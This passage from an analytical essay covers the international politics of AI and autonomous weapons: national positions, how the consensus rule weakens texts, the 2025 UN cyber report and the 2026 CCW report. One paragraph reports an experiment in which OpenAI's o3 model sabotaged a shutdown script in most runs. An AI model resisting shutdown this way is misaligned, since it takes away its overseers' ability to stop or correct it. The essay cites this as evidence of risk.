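For systems that copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown, which table applies depends on how dangerous a government believes they are. If it thinks an uncontrolled system would threaten its maker along with everyone else, the second table applies, because racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint. The first table applies if it thinks such warnings are exaggerated. Trump wrote on 14 September 2026 that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Convincing evidence about the risk could therefore help an agreement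 on these systems as much as good inspections would.

### The United States

The United States makes the fullest official case against new prohibitions in *Resolution 79/239 Artificial Intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It starts from the principle that a weapon is lawful unless the law of war forbids it. That law contains no ban on AI as such, and its rules on attacks apply whatever technology an army uses. American officials conclude that the law of war already provides the framework for military AI.

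They also argue that restrictions could lead to more deaths. AI can warn commanders that civilians are present, make weapons deactivate themselves, and hit a target with fewer munitions. A vague standard such as "meaningful human control" might also outlaw long-standing military practices. Computers helped to aim naval guns in the Second World War, and air defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot depend on them today. This is a good argument against a broadly worded ban, but a weaker one against the Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target humans directly, because that would not affect most missile defence.

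The United States separately objects to UN control of AI. In November 2025 the First Committee also voted on a general resolution on military AI, which prohibited nothing and arranged a three-day exchange of views. Klare reported that it passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and that the United States, which had supported a similar text a year earlier, joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting no. American diplomats said in their *Explanation of vote* that they would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They feared that the resolution would start a process leading to a "global governance regime", but they welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries.

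The United States took the same position in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. An American diplomat said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

By September, when AI executives were calling for slower development, Trump had extended the objection to most regulation. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that only China would welcome limits. According to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), he told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth", but that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary.

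The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported. He proposed instead that each country legislate for its own people and that international bodies share best practices. At home the administration relies largely on voluntary measures. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an executive order from June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, and explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

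The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to the UN's scientific panel, whose figures Tanner and colleagues cite. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore bind American companies first.

Trump said President Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. If that were true, q would be close to zero and racing would be the better choice in both tables. But China's minister of state security had warned a day earlier that AI endangered the country's national security, and ten days later Xi said at the White House that China and the United States both had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

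### China

Chinese officials speak more favorably of international rules. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

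At the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, Li Chijiang of China's foreign ministry said that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that governance should rest on broad consensus, with the UN playing its part. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's account, which also states that China will "advance military intelligentization", meaning the use of AI throughout its armed forces, while staying out of an arms race. China then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

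The ministry's account does not explain why, but Jin Liang, a reporter for the newspaper Beijing Daily, suggested that Beijing found principles such as "responsible use" too vague, saw nothing in the text to offset the lead of countries that had moved first, and wanted room to catch up in military AI without outside constraints. The first and third reasons seem to conflict, because a text too vague to be worth signing would do little to constrain a state that is catching up. They would be consistent if Beijing expected Western governments to define the vague terms later and then cite them against China.

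A country that is behind can gain or lose from a prohibition, depending on what the rule covers. A cap on the largest training runs slows the leader first. A ban on a weapon that the leader has already tried in combat could keep the follower from ever gaining that experience. China has more reason to welcome the first kind of rule, particularly if China helps write it. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

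### Russia

Russia's deputy UN ambassador also endorsed human control at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The endorsement came with the conditions that each state decide for itself what that control involves, and that international dialogue be intergovernmental and based on consensus. The first condition lets Russia set its own definition of human control, and the second would let it block agreement on any other.

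At a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the remark and describes the war in Ukraine as a laboratory for robot combat. A state that abstains alone gets zero in the tables, and for a state in such a war, that could mean losing soldiers and territory.

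Russia voted for the UN scientific panel on AI, which the United States rejected, but against both 2025 UN resolutions on military AI. These votes suggest that it mainly wants to keep its armed forces free of new limits.

### European states

Among the wealthy states, European governments support common rules most consistently. France used its Security Council presidency to call the September meeting, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. He asked states to write rules together within the UN. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution on military AI that Washington and Moscow opposed.

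EU states also have less to lose. Few of the leading AI developers are European, and companies in the EU already have to obey the AI Act, so a worldwide prohibition would mostly put foreign competitors under similar rules.

They are less enthusiastic where their own armies are concerned. The EU exempted military and national security uses from the AI Act. Brekelmans told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast", and that this made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. A government can sincerely pursue both aims, but in the first table, developing military AI tends to take priority.

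### Developing countries

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America worry instead about being denied access to AI. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact on digital cooperation, told Goldberg that developing countries had asked whether safety was a way to prevent access. Some feared a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty let five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. The other parties renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, which has not led to disarmament.

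The comparison has some substance. A licensing rule for large training runs has no immediate effect on a country without a large data centre, but it could stop that country from building a competitive model in ten years. Companies already above the threshold would have models, engineers and probably some influence over the regulator.

Priorities also differ. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Dwan thinks governments are now moving closer together on safety, and interest in AI has grown. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International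 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Developing countries may also be the targets of systems that a prohibition would cover. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the recent conflict between India and Pakistan was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. He said AI makes force easier to use and leaves less time for diplomacy, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. A government in this position might support a ban on certain weapons but resist limits on training, and a promise of access to civilian AI might win its support for both. Guterres asked for guaranteed access for developing countries when he opened the July dialogue.

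### The argument that rivals would sign and cheat

Some American analysts reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody obeyed it in China. They argue that Beijing favours AI agreements because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and would benefit if others slowed down. On this view, pL in the first table would be high for the United States and close to zero for China.

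They think that p, the chance of detecting a violation, would be low because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. Their example for L, the penalty for a violation, is the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew that Germany was violating the treaty's arms limits but lacked the political will to act. This is a strong example because p was high and the treaty failed anyway. States that spend heavily on verification but never agree on how to respond to violations could repeat the mistake.

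The claim about detection is fair for most rules on use, but it is too general, because inspectors can count the chips that large training runs need. Dodge and Hochberg rely on the same fact when they propose denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, though they concede that smugglers and cloud services get around the current controls. If the United States could track chips well enough to keep them out of China, it would have a good start on counting them under a treaty, but it would still need to find out how their owners were using them.

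Their argument also assumes that winning is safe for the winner. Yet they cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible". If later systems behaved like this outside a test, a state might gain less from racing alone than from mutual restraint. It would then have less incentive to cheat, and their case depends on that incentive. The case is also weak for nuclear launches, where most states would gain little from a secret violation.

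Jin wrote that China and the United States each fear that the other would break its commitments or benefit from restraint without practising it. Jin added that secrecy makes military rules very hard to verify. In *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (The Conversation, 2026), Mark Tsagas blamed a similar fear for the poor result in A Coruña. He said the American and Chinese refusals had probably made other countries hesitate.

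### A Coruña and the earlier summits

The A Coruña meeting was the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands started in 2023. Each summit produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
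| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The entry for China in 2023 follows Hiebert, but Reuters describes both earlier summits as excluding China. The later total for A Coruña comes from an updated list of endorsers, *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The list includes Pakistan, Kenya, Ghana and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

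REAIM (2026) only invites states and others to "consider" risk assessments before they deploy AI systems, and to share "appropriate information" on national policies where this is consistent with national security. It calls for human involvement that is "appropriate" to the context, and it does not forbid any weapon or use of AI. An expert commission advising the summits had recommended that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike. Most states seem to have less to lose from this red line than from any other. The summit text takes note of the commission's report but leaves out that recommendation.

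Negotiators often weaken a text because they believe more states will then accept it. The summits offer some support for this belief. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The third text was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice, and it received fewer signatures. Three months before, 166 states had voted for the resolution on military AI, which called for little more than further discussion. However, voting for a resolution takes less commitment than signing a list of practices.

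Politics probably explains more of the fall. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn attribute it largely to the rift between the United States and its allies. Governments unsure where they stand with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. Both great powers also sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul.

The American record supports the same conclusion. The United States had led its own Political Declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by March 2025. Like the A Coruña text, that declaration called for trained personnel, rigorous testing and well-defined uses for each system. Washington had already accepted these commitments, so their content can hardly have been the main obstacle in 2026.

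A vaguer text might have brought back some of the governments that Afina described, but probably not the United States, which had just voted against a three-day exchange of views because of where the talks might lead. It could even have made China less willing to join, if Jin is right that Beijing already thought the principles too vague to be worth signing.

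## Why the consensus rule produces weaker texts

In a 1980 study of fisheries talks in the North-East Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal wrote that when all the significant parties must agree, and they judge a proposal only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...". Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious program.

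Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* sets out the assumptions behind that law. The first is that international decisions are agreements, so they need the consent of every state they will apply to. The others are that governments rationally compare what they expect from each option, and that they count only their own gains and losses. In 1998 Underdal added that only "pivotal" parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. The United States turned out not to be pivotal for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took effect even though the US had repudiated it.

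Consensus is often a habit rather than a legal requirement. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47 percent of cases but the actual practice in 79 percent.

### Five states and one text

Suppose five states are negotiating a common limit on some use of AI, with a strictness between 0 (no limit) and 10 (a complete ban). State A accepts any text up to strictness 9, B up to 8, C up to 7, D up to 4 and E up to 1. In that order, they account for 5, 5, 10, 30 and 50 percent of this use. Under consensus the text has strictness 1, because E objects to anything stricter.

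A crude way to value a text is to multiply its strictness by the percentage of the activity it covers. This assumes that each step in strictness does equal good and each percent of the activity does equal harm.

| Strictness | States that accept | Share covered | Value if harms add up | Value if one outsider defeats the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 50% | 200 | 0 |
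| 7 | A, B, C | 20% | 140 | 0 |
| 8 | A, B | 10% | 80 | 0 |
| 9 | A | 5% | 45 | 0 |

If harms add up across states, the best text has strictness 4, leaves out E, the largest state, and is worth twice as much as the consensus text. Mass surveillance roughly fits this case because its harm is mostly domestic, so the citizens of A to D benefit from the rule whatever E does.

The result depends on E's share of the activity. If that share were s percent, the text with strictness 4 would be worth 4 × (100 − s), which falls to 100 when s reaches 75. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so for a limit on large training runs, a moderately strict text without the United States might do no more good than a very weak one with it.

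The last column shows the same case as a weakest-link problem, such as an AI system that could spread across borders by copying itself. Any text without E now provides no benefit, so E is pivotal in Underdal's sense, and the text has to be diluted from 4 to 1 to provide any. The 100 in the first row may still overstate the consensus text's benefit. If a rule needs strictness 5 to stop the danger, a text with strictness 1 also provides no benefit, however many states accept it.

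Many harms fall between these two cases. If E's absence cancels a fraction f of the benefit, the text with strictness 4 is worth 200 × (1 − f), so it is better than the consensus text only if f is below one half. For undisclosed impersonation, f depends on how many fraudsters move to E and keep calling people in the other four states.

Rivalry can also shrink the group. D might accept strictness 4 for a weapon only if its rival E accepts it too. Without D, the best text is the one among A, B and C, worth 140. If C then leaves because D did, the best text is worth 80, and the four states would have done better to accept E's terms.

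### What can move the least enthusiastic state

The simplest way to extend Underdal's model is to let states compensate one another. If the others paid E to accept strictness 4, the text would be worth 400 instead of 200. The payment makes sense if it covers E's losses and is less than the others gain. They can also pay E's allies. In the 1980s Britain was the least willing member in European talks on pollution from large combustion plants, which required unanimity. Hovi and Sprinz recount that other governments compensated the states that had sided with Britain, and the British government, once isolated, conceded. For AI, the compensation might be chips, training or access to models. But a state hoping for compensation has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

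Negotiators can also offer E something on another subject, which Underdal excluded by assuming that states judge a proposal on its own merits. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, negotiate a package in which nothing is final until everything is. This lets a government accept a loss on farming in exchange for a gain on services, but one dispute can hold up the whole package. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) partly attributes the failure of the Doha Round, which members effectively abandoned after 14 years, to this practice. The previous round succeeded only after the United States and the European Community used their power to force a conclusion.

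A third option is to let states accept different obligations. If each of the five states commits to the strictest rule it can accept, the total value is 45 + 40 + 70 + 120 + 50 = 325, without any payment. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same deal wastes incentives, because states' compliance costs differ, but that tailored deals cost more to negotiate. Tailoring doesn't help with a weakest-link problem, since E is still at strictness 1. It also fits awkwardly with a red line, which is supposed to forbid the same thing to everybody, and some developing countries already fear a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms.

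A reservation has a similar effect, except that the state chooses its own exception. If E joined the text with strictness 4 but reserved the right to observe only strictness 1, the text would be worth 250. But A to D might then make reservations of their own, and if they all went down to E's level, the value would return to 100. Non-binding texts have a looser equivalent, in which governments let a text pass and then record their disagreements. After a UN group adopted a report on cyber security in July 2025, the UN's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) collected such statements.

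Fear of criticism can also stop a state from blocking a text. Suppose each step above strictness 1 lowers E's payoff by one unit, and criticism for blocking alone would lower it by two. E will then accept strictness 3, and the consensus text is worth 300. This pressure is weaker when several states block together and share the blame. Hovi and Sprinz contrast Britain's concession with European talks on catalytic converters, where enough governments were reluctant to stall stricter rules for small cars. Those rules became possible after the Community replaced unanimity with majority voting.

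### What happens when nobody agrees

Underdal assumed that if talks failed, each state would go back to deciding for itself. In many organisations, however, an existing rule stays in force until members agree to change it, so consensus protects that rule. If the five states already had a rule with strictness 4 and E wanted to reduce it to 1, any of the others could block the change. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of Britain, which in 1996 and 1997 led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. The group failed because treaty changes needed unanimity.

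Trade disputes show how much it matters whether consensus is needed to adopt a decision or to reject it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, a panel's ruling took effect only if members adopted it by consensus, so the losing country could block it. The WTO reversed this, and a ruling now stands unless members agree by consensus to reject it. But members kept a veto over appointments to the appeals body, and Bearce and colleagues report that by December 2019 American vetoes had left it with one judge, two fewer than it needed to hear a case.

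The order of proposals can also matter. Suppose one state prefers a strict text and another a mild one, but both would accept either rather than have no text, and neither can credibly threaten to walk out. If the chair proposes the strict text first, the less ambitious state can block it, knowing that the other will accept the mild text next. If the chair proposes the mild text first, the more ambitious state can block it and get the strict one. The consensus rule therefore does not always favour the least ambitious state, and a chair who controls the agenda has some influence over the result.

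### Research on depth and participation

The five-state example is built so that a stricter text always loses members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a mathematical model to show that this trade-off between strictness and membership follows from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. He imagined five polluting states. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2. If all five negotiate a treaty with different limits for each, total pollution falls from 6 units to 2.18. If only the first four make a treaty, it falls to 3.47.

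The four keener states also cut their own pollution further in the larger treaty, to about 0.84 units in total, compared with 1.47 in the smaller one. They gain from the fifth state's cuts, so they are willing to give up more in return. Adding a reluctant state therefore makes this treaty deeper. In Gilligan's model, however, pollution adds up across states. A prohibition is close to the case he excluded, because it sets the same limit for everyone. His result is more encouraging for reporting duties or safety standards, which can vary between countries, than for red lines.

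*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, counting how many countries had ratified each by 2006. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30 percent fewer ratifications than those without, after controlling for their age, subject and other features. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. A procedure for settling disputes was associated with 29 percent more ratifications, and aid for developing countries with 648 percent more, or about seven and a half times as many.

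Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to water down a treaty to attract members. That seems too optimistic for AI prohibitions, which depend on the kind of specificity that reduced ratification in their study. The study also covers only completed treaties, so its data leave out targets that negotiators removed to get agreement and treaties that they never finished. They acknowledge that they therefore probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states. They also suspect that many of the monitoring and enforcement clauses have little force, in which case governments would have no reason to avoid them.

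The figure for aid needs similar caution, because negotiators are most likely to offer aid in treaties that need many developing countries. The number of ratifications is also a poor measure of coverage. In the example, losing E would cut the number of parties by a fifth but the activity covered by half.

An earlier version of the same study, *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, found that specific obligations had only a small and statistically insignificant effect. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi, examined individual countries' ratification decisions and found that strong obligations, monitoring and enforcement did make ratification less likely. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov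 argue that the trade-off affects a group's first trade agreement, when its members want very different things, and expect it to disappear in later ones. If the same holds for AI, strict rules and wide membership would be hardest to combine in the first treaty.

Bearce and colleagues studied the consensus rule more directly, using a standard model of trade between pairs of countries to estimate how much the GATT and then the WTO increased it. Each had its largest effect when it had the fewest members, and the effect eventually became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. They attribute this to consensus, which made it harder to agree on new rules and, under the GATT, to enforce old ones. Another explanation is that tariffs were very high after the Second World War, so the first members could make large cuts easily and quickly.

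### The UN cyber report of July 2025

A negotiation with published drafts allows a rough test of Underdal's law. From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to all UN members, which had to act by consensus, discussed the security of information and communications technology. Its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, issued a Zero Draft of the final report and two revisions before the group adopted the last version on 11 July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) and CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report* (2025) describe the changes, and the UN (2025) published the final wording.

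| Subject | Earlier draft or proposal | Final report | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a cyber operation counts as a use of force | When its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force | No test, but a reminder of the UN Charter's ban on force | Russia, Cuba, Iran |
| Peaceful use | Use for "exclusively" peaceful purposes | Use for peaceful purposes, and in line with international law | United States, Italy, Brazil, El Salvador |
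| Commercial hacking tools | Safeguards and oversight for the market | A warning that threats will grow "without meaningful action" | Russia; Iran wanted more discussion |
| Checklist for carrying out existing voluntary norms | Adoption | More discussion "with a view to its finalization" | Russia, Iran |
| UN fund to help poorer states | Creation of the fund | Postponed | United States |
| Standing group on international law | One of three permanent groups | No such group | United States, EU, China |

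Each change reduced the report's precision, scope or commitments, as the law predicts, but the least enthusiastic party differed from subject to subject. Russia and its allies opposed the test for the use of force, and the United States opposed the fund. When the least enthusiastic party sets the limit on each subject, the whole text can end up weaker than anything a single government would have written. In principle, Russia could have accepted the test in return for American support for the fund, but there is no sign that either side would have wanted that exchange.

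Several of the governments that most wanted international law to apply online objected to a permanent group for discussing it. American diplomats feared that other states would use the group to promote a new binding treaty, and the EU said that separating law from the other subjects would produce incoherent results.

Some of the weakening happened before the final session. The first revision, which Gafoor issued before the July talks, no longer contained the test for the use of force. In a letter that the UN (2025) circulated on 10 July, he told delegations that he had made his latest adjustments "with the aim of reaching consensus". A chair who expects an objection to a sentence will often remove it early, so counting formal objections would miss much of the veto's effect.

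A few changes strengthened the text instead. The Zero Draft asked states to ensure that the trade in hacking tools was "consistent with international law". The first revision replaced this with the vaguer "for lawful purposes", and the final report restored the original phrase. States also created a permanent group on helping countries build their cyber defences, although the United States and Canada had opposed it. Underdal's law does not explain that concession. Perhaps the two governments thought a discussion group would commit them to little, particularly once the fund had been dropped.

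Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), written by a group that campaigns for human rights online, suggested that the final report might be "simply the lowest common denominator". The report does reaffirm that international law applies, so the paper overstates its case when it complains that the chair removed earlier language saying so. But although dozens of states had asked for more, the report quotes a 2021 passage that only calls for further study of the principles of international humanitarian law, and it omits an earlier reference to a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations.

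Nobody ran the same negotiation under a majority rule, so the drafts cannot show how much of the loss the consensus rule caused. Russia and the United States would have disagreed about most of these subjects under any rule. A majority could probably have voted to keep some of the stronger sentences, but the outvoted governments might then have ignored them.

### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus can point out that a vote does not bind the losers. Gilligan notes that a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign it. The majority that adopted Russia's AI resolution in committee in November 2026, for example, cannot make the Western states that opposed it share their technology. A powerful state that expects to lose every vote also has less reason to attend, and if it stays away, the others lose the chance to persuade it.

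Consensus can also discourage free riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. In Gilligan's example, the fifth state would be slightly better off outside the treaty while the other four cut their pollution. But Gilligan assumes that one refusal stops the treaty, so the fifth state joins because there would otherwise be no restraint to exploit. Requiring everyone's agreement has this advantage only if the other four would actually give up without the fifth. If they are likely to go ahead anyway, the fifth state can wait for them to do so.

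The veto protects small states from rules that larger countries write for them. A government with one cyber specialist can object to a reporting duty it could not carry out, and the chair has to deal with the objection. Under majority voting, the sponsors could ignore it once they had enough votes. The protection is weaker in practice, because a small state that blocks alone may face pressure that the United States or Russia would not, as the end of the last successful trade round suggests. The veto also doesn't give states the provisions they want. African and Arab states asked for predictable funding in the cyber talks, and the consensus rule helped their opponents postpone it.

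A veto can make governments more willing to discuss a difficult subject. When American diplomats objected to the group on international law, Egypt replied that any recommendation from it would still need consensus, so nobody had to fear the discussion. This did not persuade the United States, which has since made the same complaint about talks on military AI.

Supporters also value continuity. The 2025 report reaffirmed 11 voluntary norms and a series of UN reports going back to 2010, all of which states had adopted by consensus. A government will find it harder to reject a text it allowed to pass than one it voted against. UNIDIR's *Analysing the Open-Ended Working Group on security* describes how the temporary talks led to a permanent UN forum, and UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) presents the group's four consensus reports as proof that multilateral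 diplomacy can succeed. Guterres said the reports showed that "collective action is still possible", according to IISD (2025). UN officials and institutes have an interest in that conclusion, and a group can reach consensus by leaving out the most important issues. Global Partners Digital warned against treating consensus "as an end in itself".

There is little evidence that a veto makes states more willing to join a treaty. Bernauer and colleagues found that a unanimity rule for members' decisions had no significant effect on ratification. They had expected the rule to increase ratification, because states give up less control when they join such a treaty.

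## How the autonomous weapons text was weakened in 2026

CCW states weakened two texts on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2026. In September, they finished the expert group's report on what a future agreement might contain. In November, they settled the mandate for the group's next round of work at the Review Conference, which they hold every five years. Both texts required consensus.

The expert group had worked since 2024 under an instruction to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Each element is a paragraph that a later treaty or declaration could use. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed a rolling text in 2024, and the group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. He called the outcome "monumental" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the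 transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that it was "quite below our expectations".

### What the expert group's report lost

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists rolling texts from 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, draft reports from 7 July and 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The December *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, 2025) forbids the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve this, such as limits on the area, duration and number of attacks.

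States had provisionally accepted this wording on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any government could therefore reopen any paragraph up to the last night.

The table compares earlier wording with the final report. It draws on a list of deletions compiled by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, on the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and on what delegates said in September.

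| Subject | Earlier wording | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | December: states must take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | No references to design or development |
| Ethics | December: "due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
| Technical qualities | July: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Deleted |
| Law that the human role must uphold | December: "international law, in particular IHL" | IHL only (Human Rights Watch), or "international law applicable in armed conflict" (the chair) |
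| Human role | December: "human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Targets chosen by people | December: a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator set the target's parameters | A further sentence treats a "specific group of targets" differently |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | December: states "shall refrain", with an exemption for training and countermeasures | Deleted |
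| Kinds of target | December: only "military objects" | Deleted |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | December: no significant change without human intervention | Left out |
| Later modifications to the weapon | December: states should review those with a significant effect on targeting | Left out |

Some of these losses came before the final session. The ICRC complained in August that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The December wording had been "military objects", which the ICRC treated as the same restriction. It wanted the rule because a tank remains a military objective, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon.

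The four technical qualities are not in the December version, so comparing that version with the final report would not reveal their deletion. They entered the text at some point before 7 July, when they appeared in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not accept terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of IHL. He kept the paragraph, with an added explanation, because it mattered to "a large number of delegations", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

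His compromise lasted about a day before American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text on the last day of the talks, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). They got states to delete the requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, the reference to ethics, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike.

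The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transfer. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. Replacing it with "should" would have been worse, because that could have made an existing legal obligation look optional. He suggested that states might return to the paragraph in later negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion but did not insist on keeping the paragraph.

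The change in word order from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" may also prove important. "Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the first phrase but only to "judgment" in the second, so a government could argue that software supplies the control, for example by keeping a drone inside a set area. Italy's delegate described the human role in the final report as exercised "directly or indirectly". Even so, Human Rights Watch counts the paragraph among the report's positive parts, because it still makes human control and judgment necessary for complying with the law.

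Human Rights Watch and the chair describe the narrowing of the law differently. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", covers more than IHL because parts of human rights law also apply during war. Under either description, the requirement no longer applies in peacetime. The ICRC had warned that police and security forces might acquire autonomous weapons that target people, although human rights law allows them to use such force only as a last resort.

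### What the report gained

States agreed for the first time on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, something the American delegate said had "long eluded us". Before states adopted the definition, In den Bosch recorded how he understood it, in a session that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September. A weapon is covered if it "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's designed purpose or primary function. The capability test is a gain in scope, because a government cannot exempt an armed drone by declaring that its main job is surveillance.

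In his oral statement, the chair also explained the new phrase "specific group of targets". It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and the weapon selects which objects within it to strike, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This reading prevents the phrase from becoming a very large exemption, but a government that prefers a broader reading could argue that the oral statement does not bind it.

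The report also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and a section on accountability. The two governments that did most to weaken the report accepted that IHL applies to these weapons and that complying with IHL takes some form of human judgment. By the end of the session, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or 55 percent of its members.

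### One attack under the earlier and the final wording

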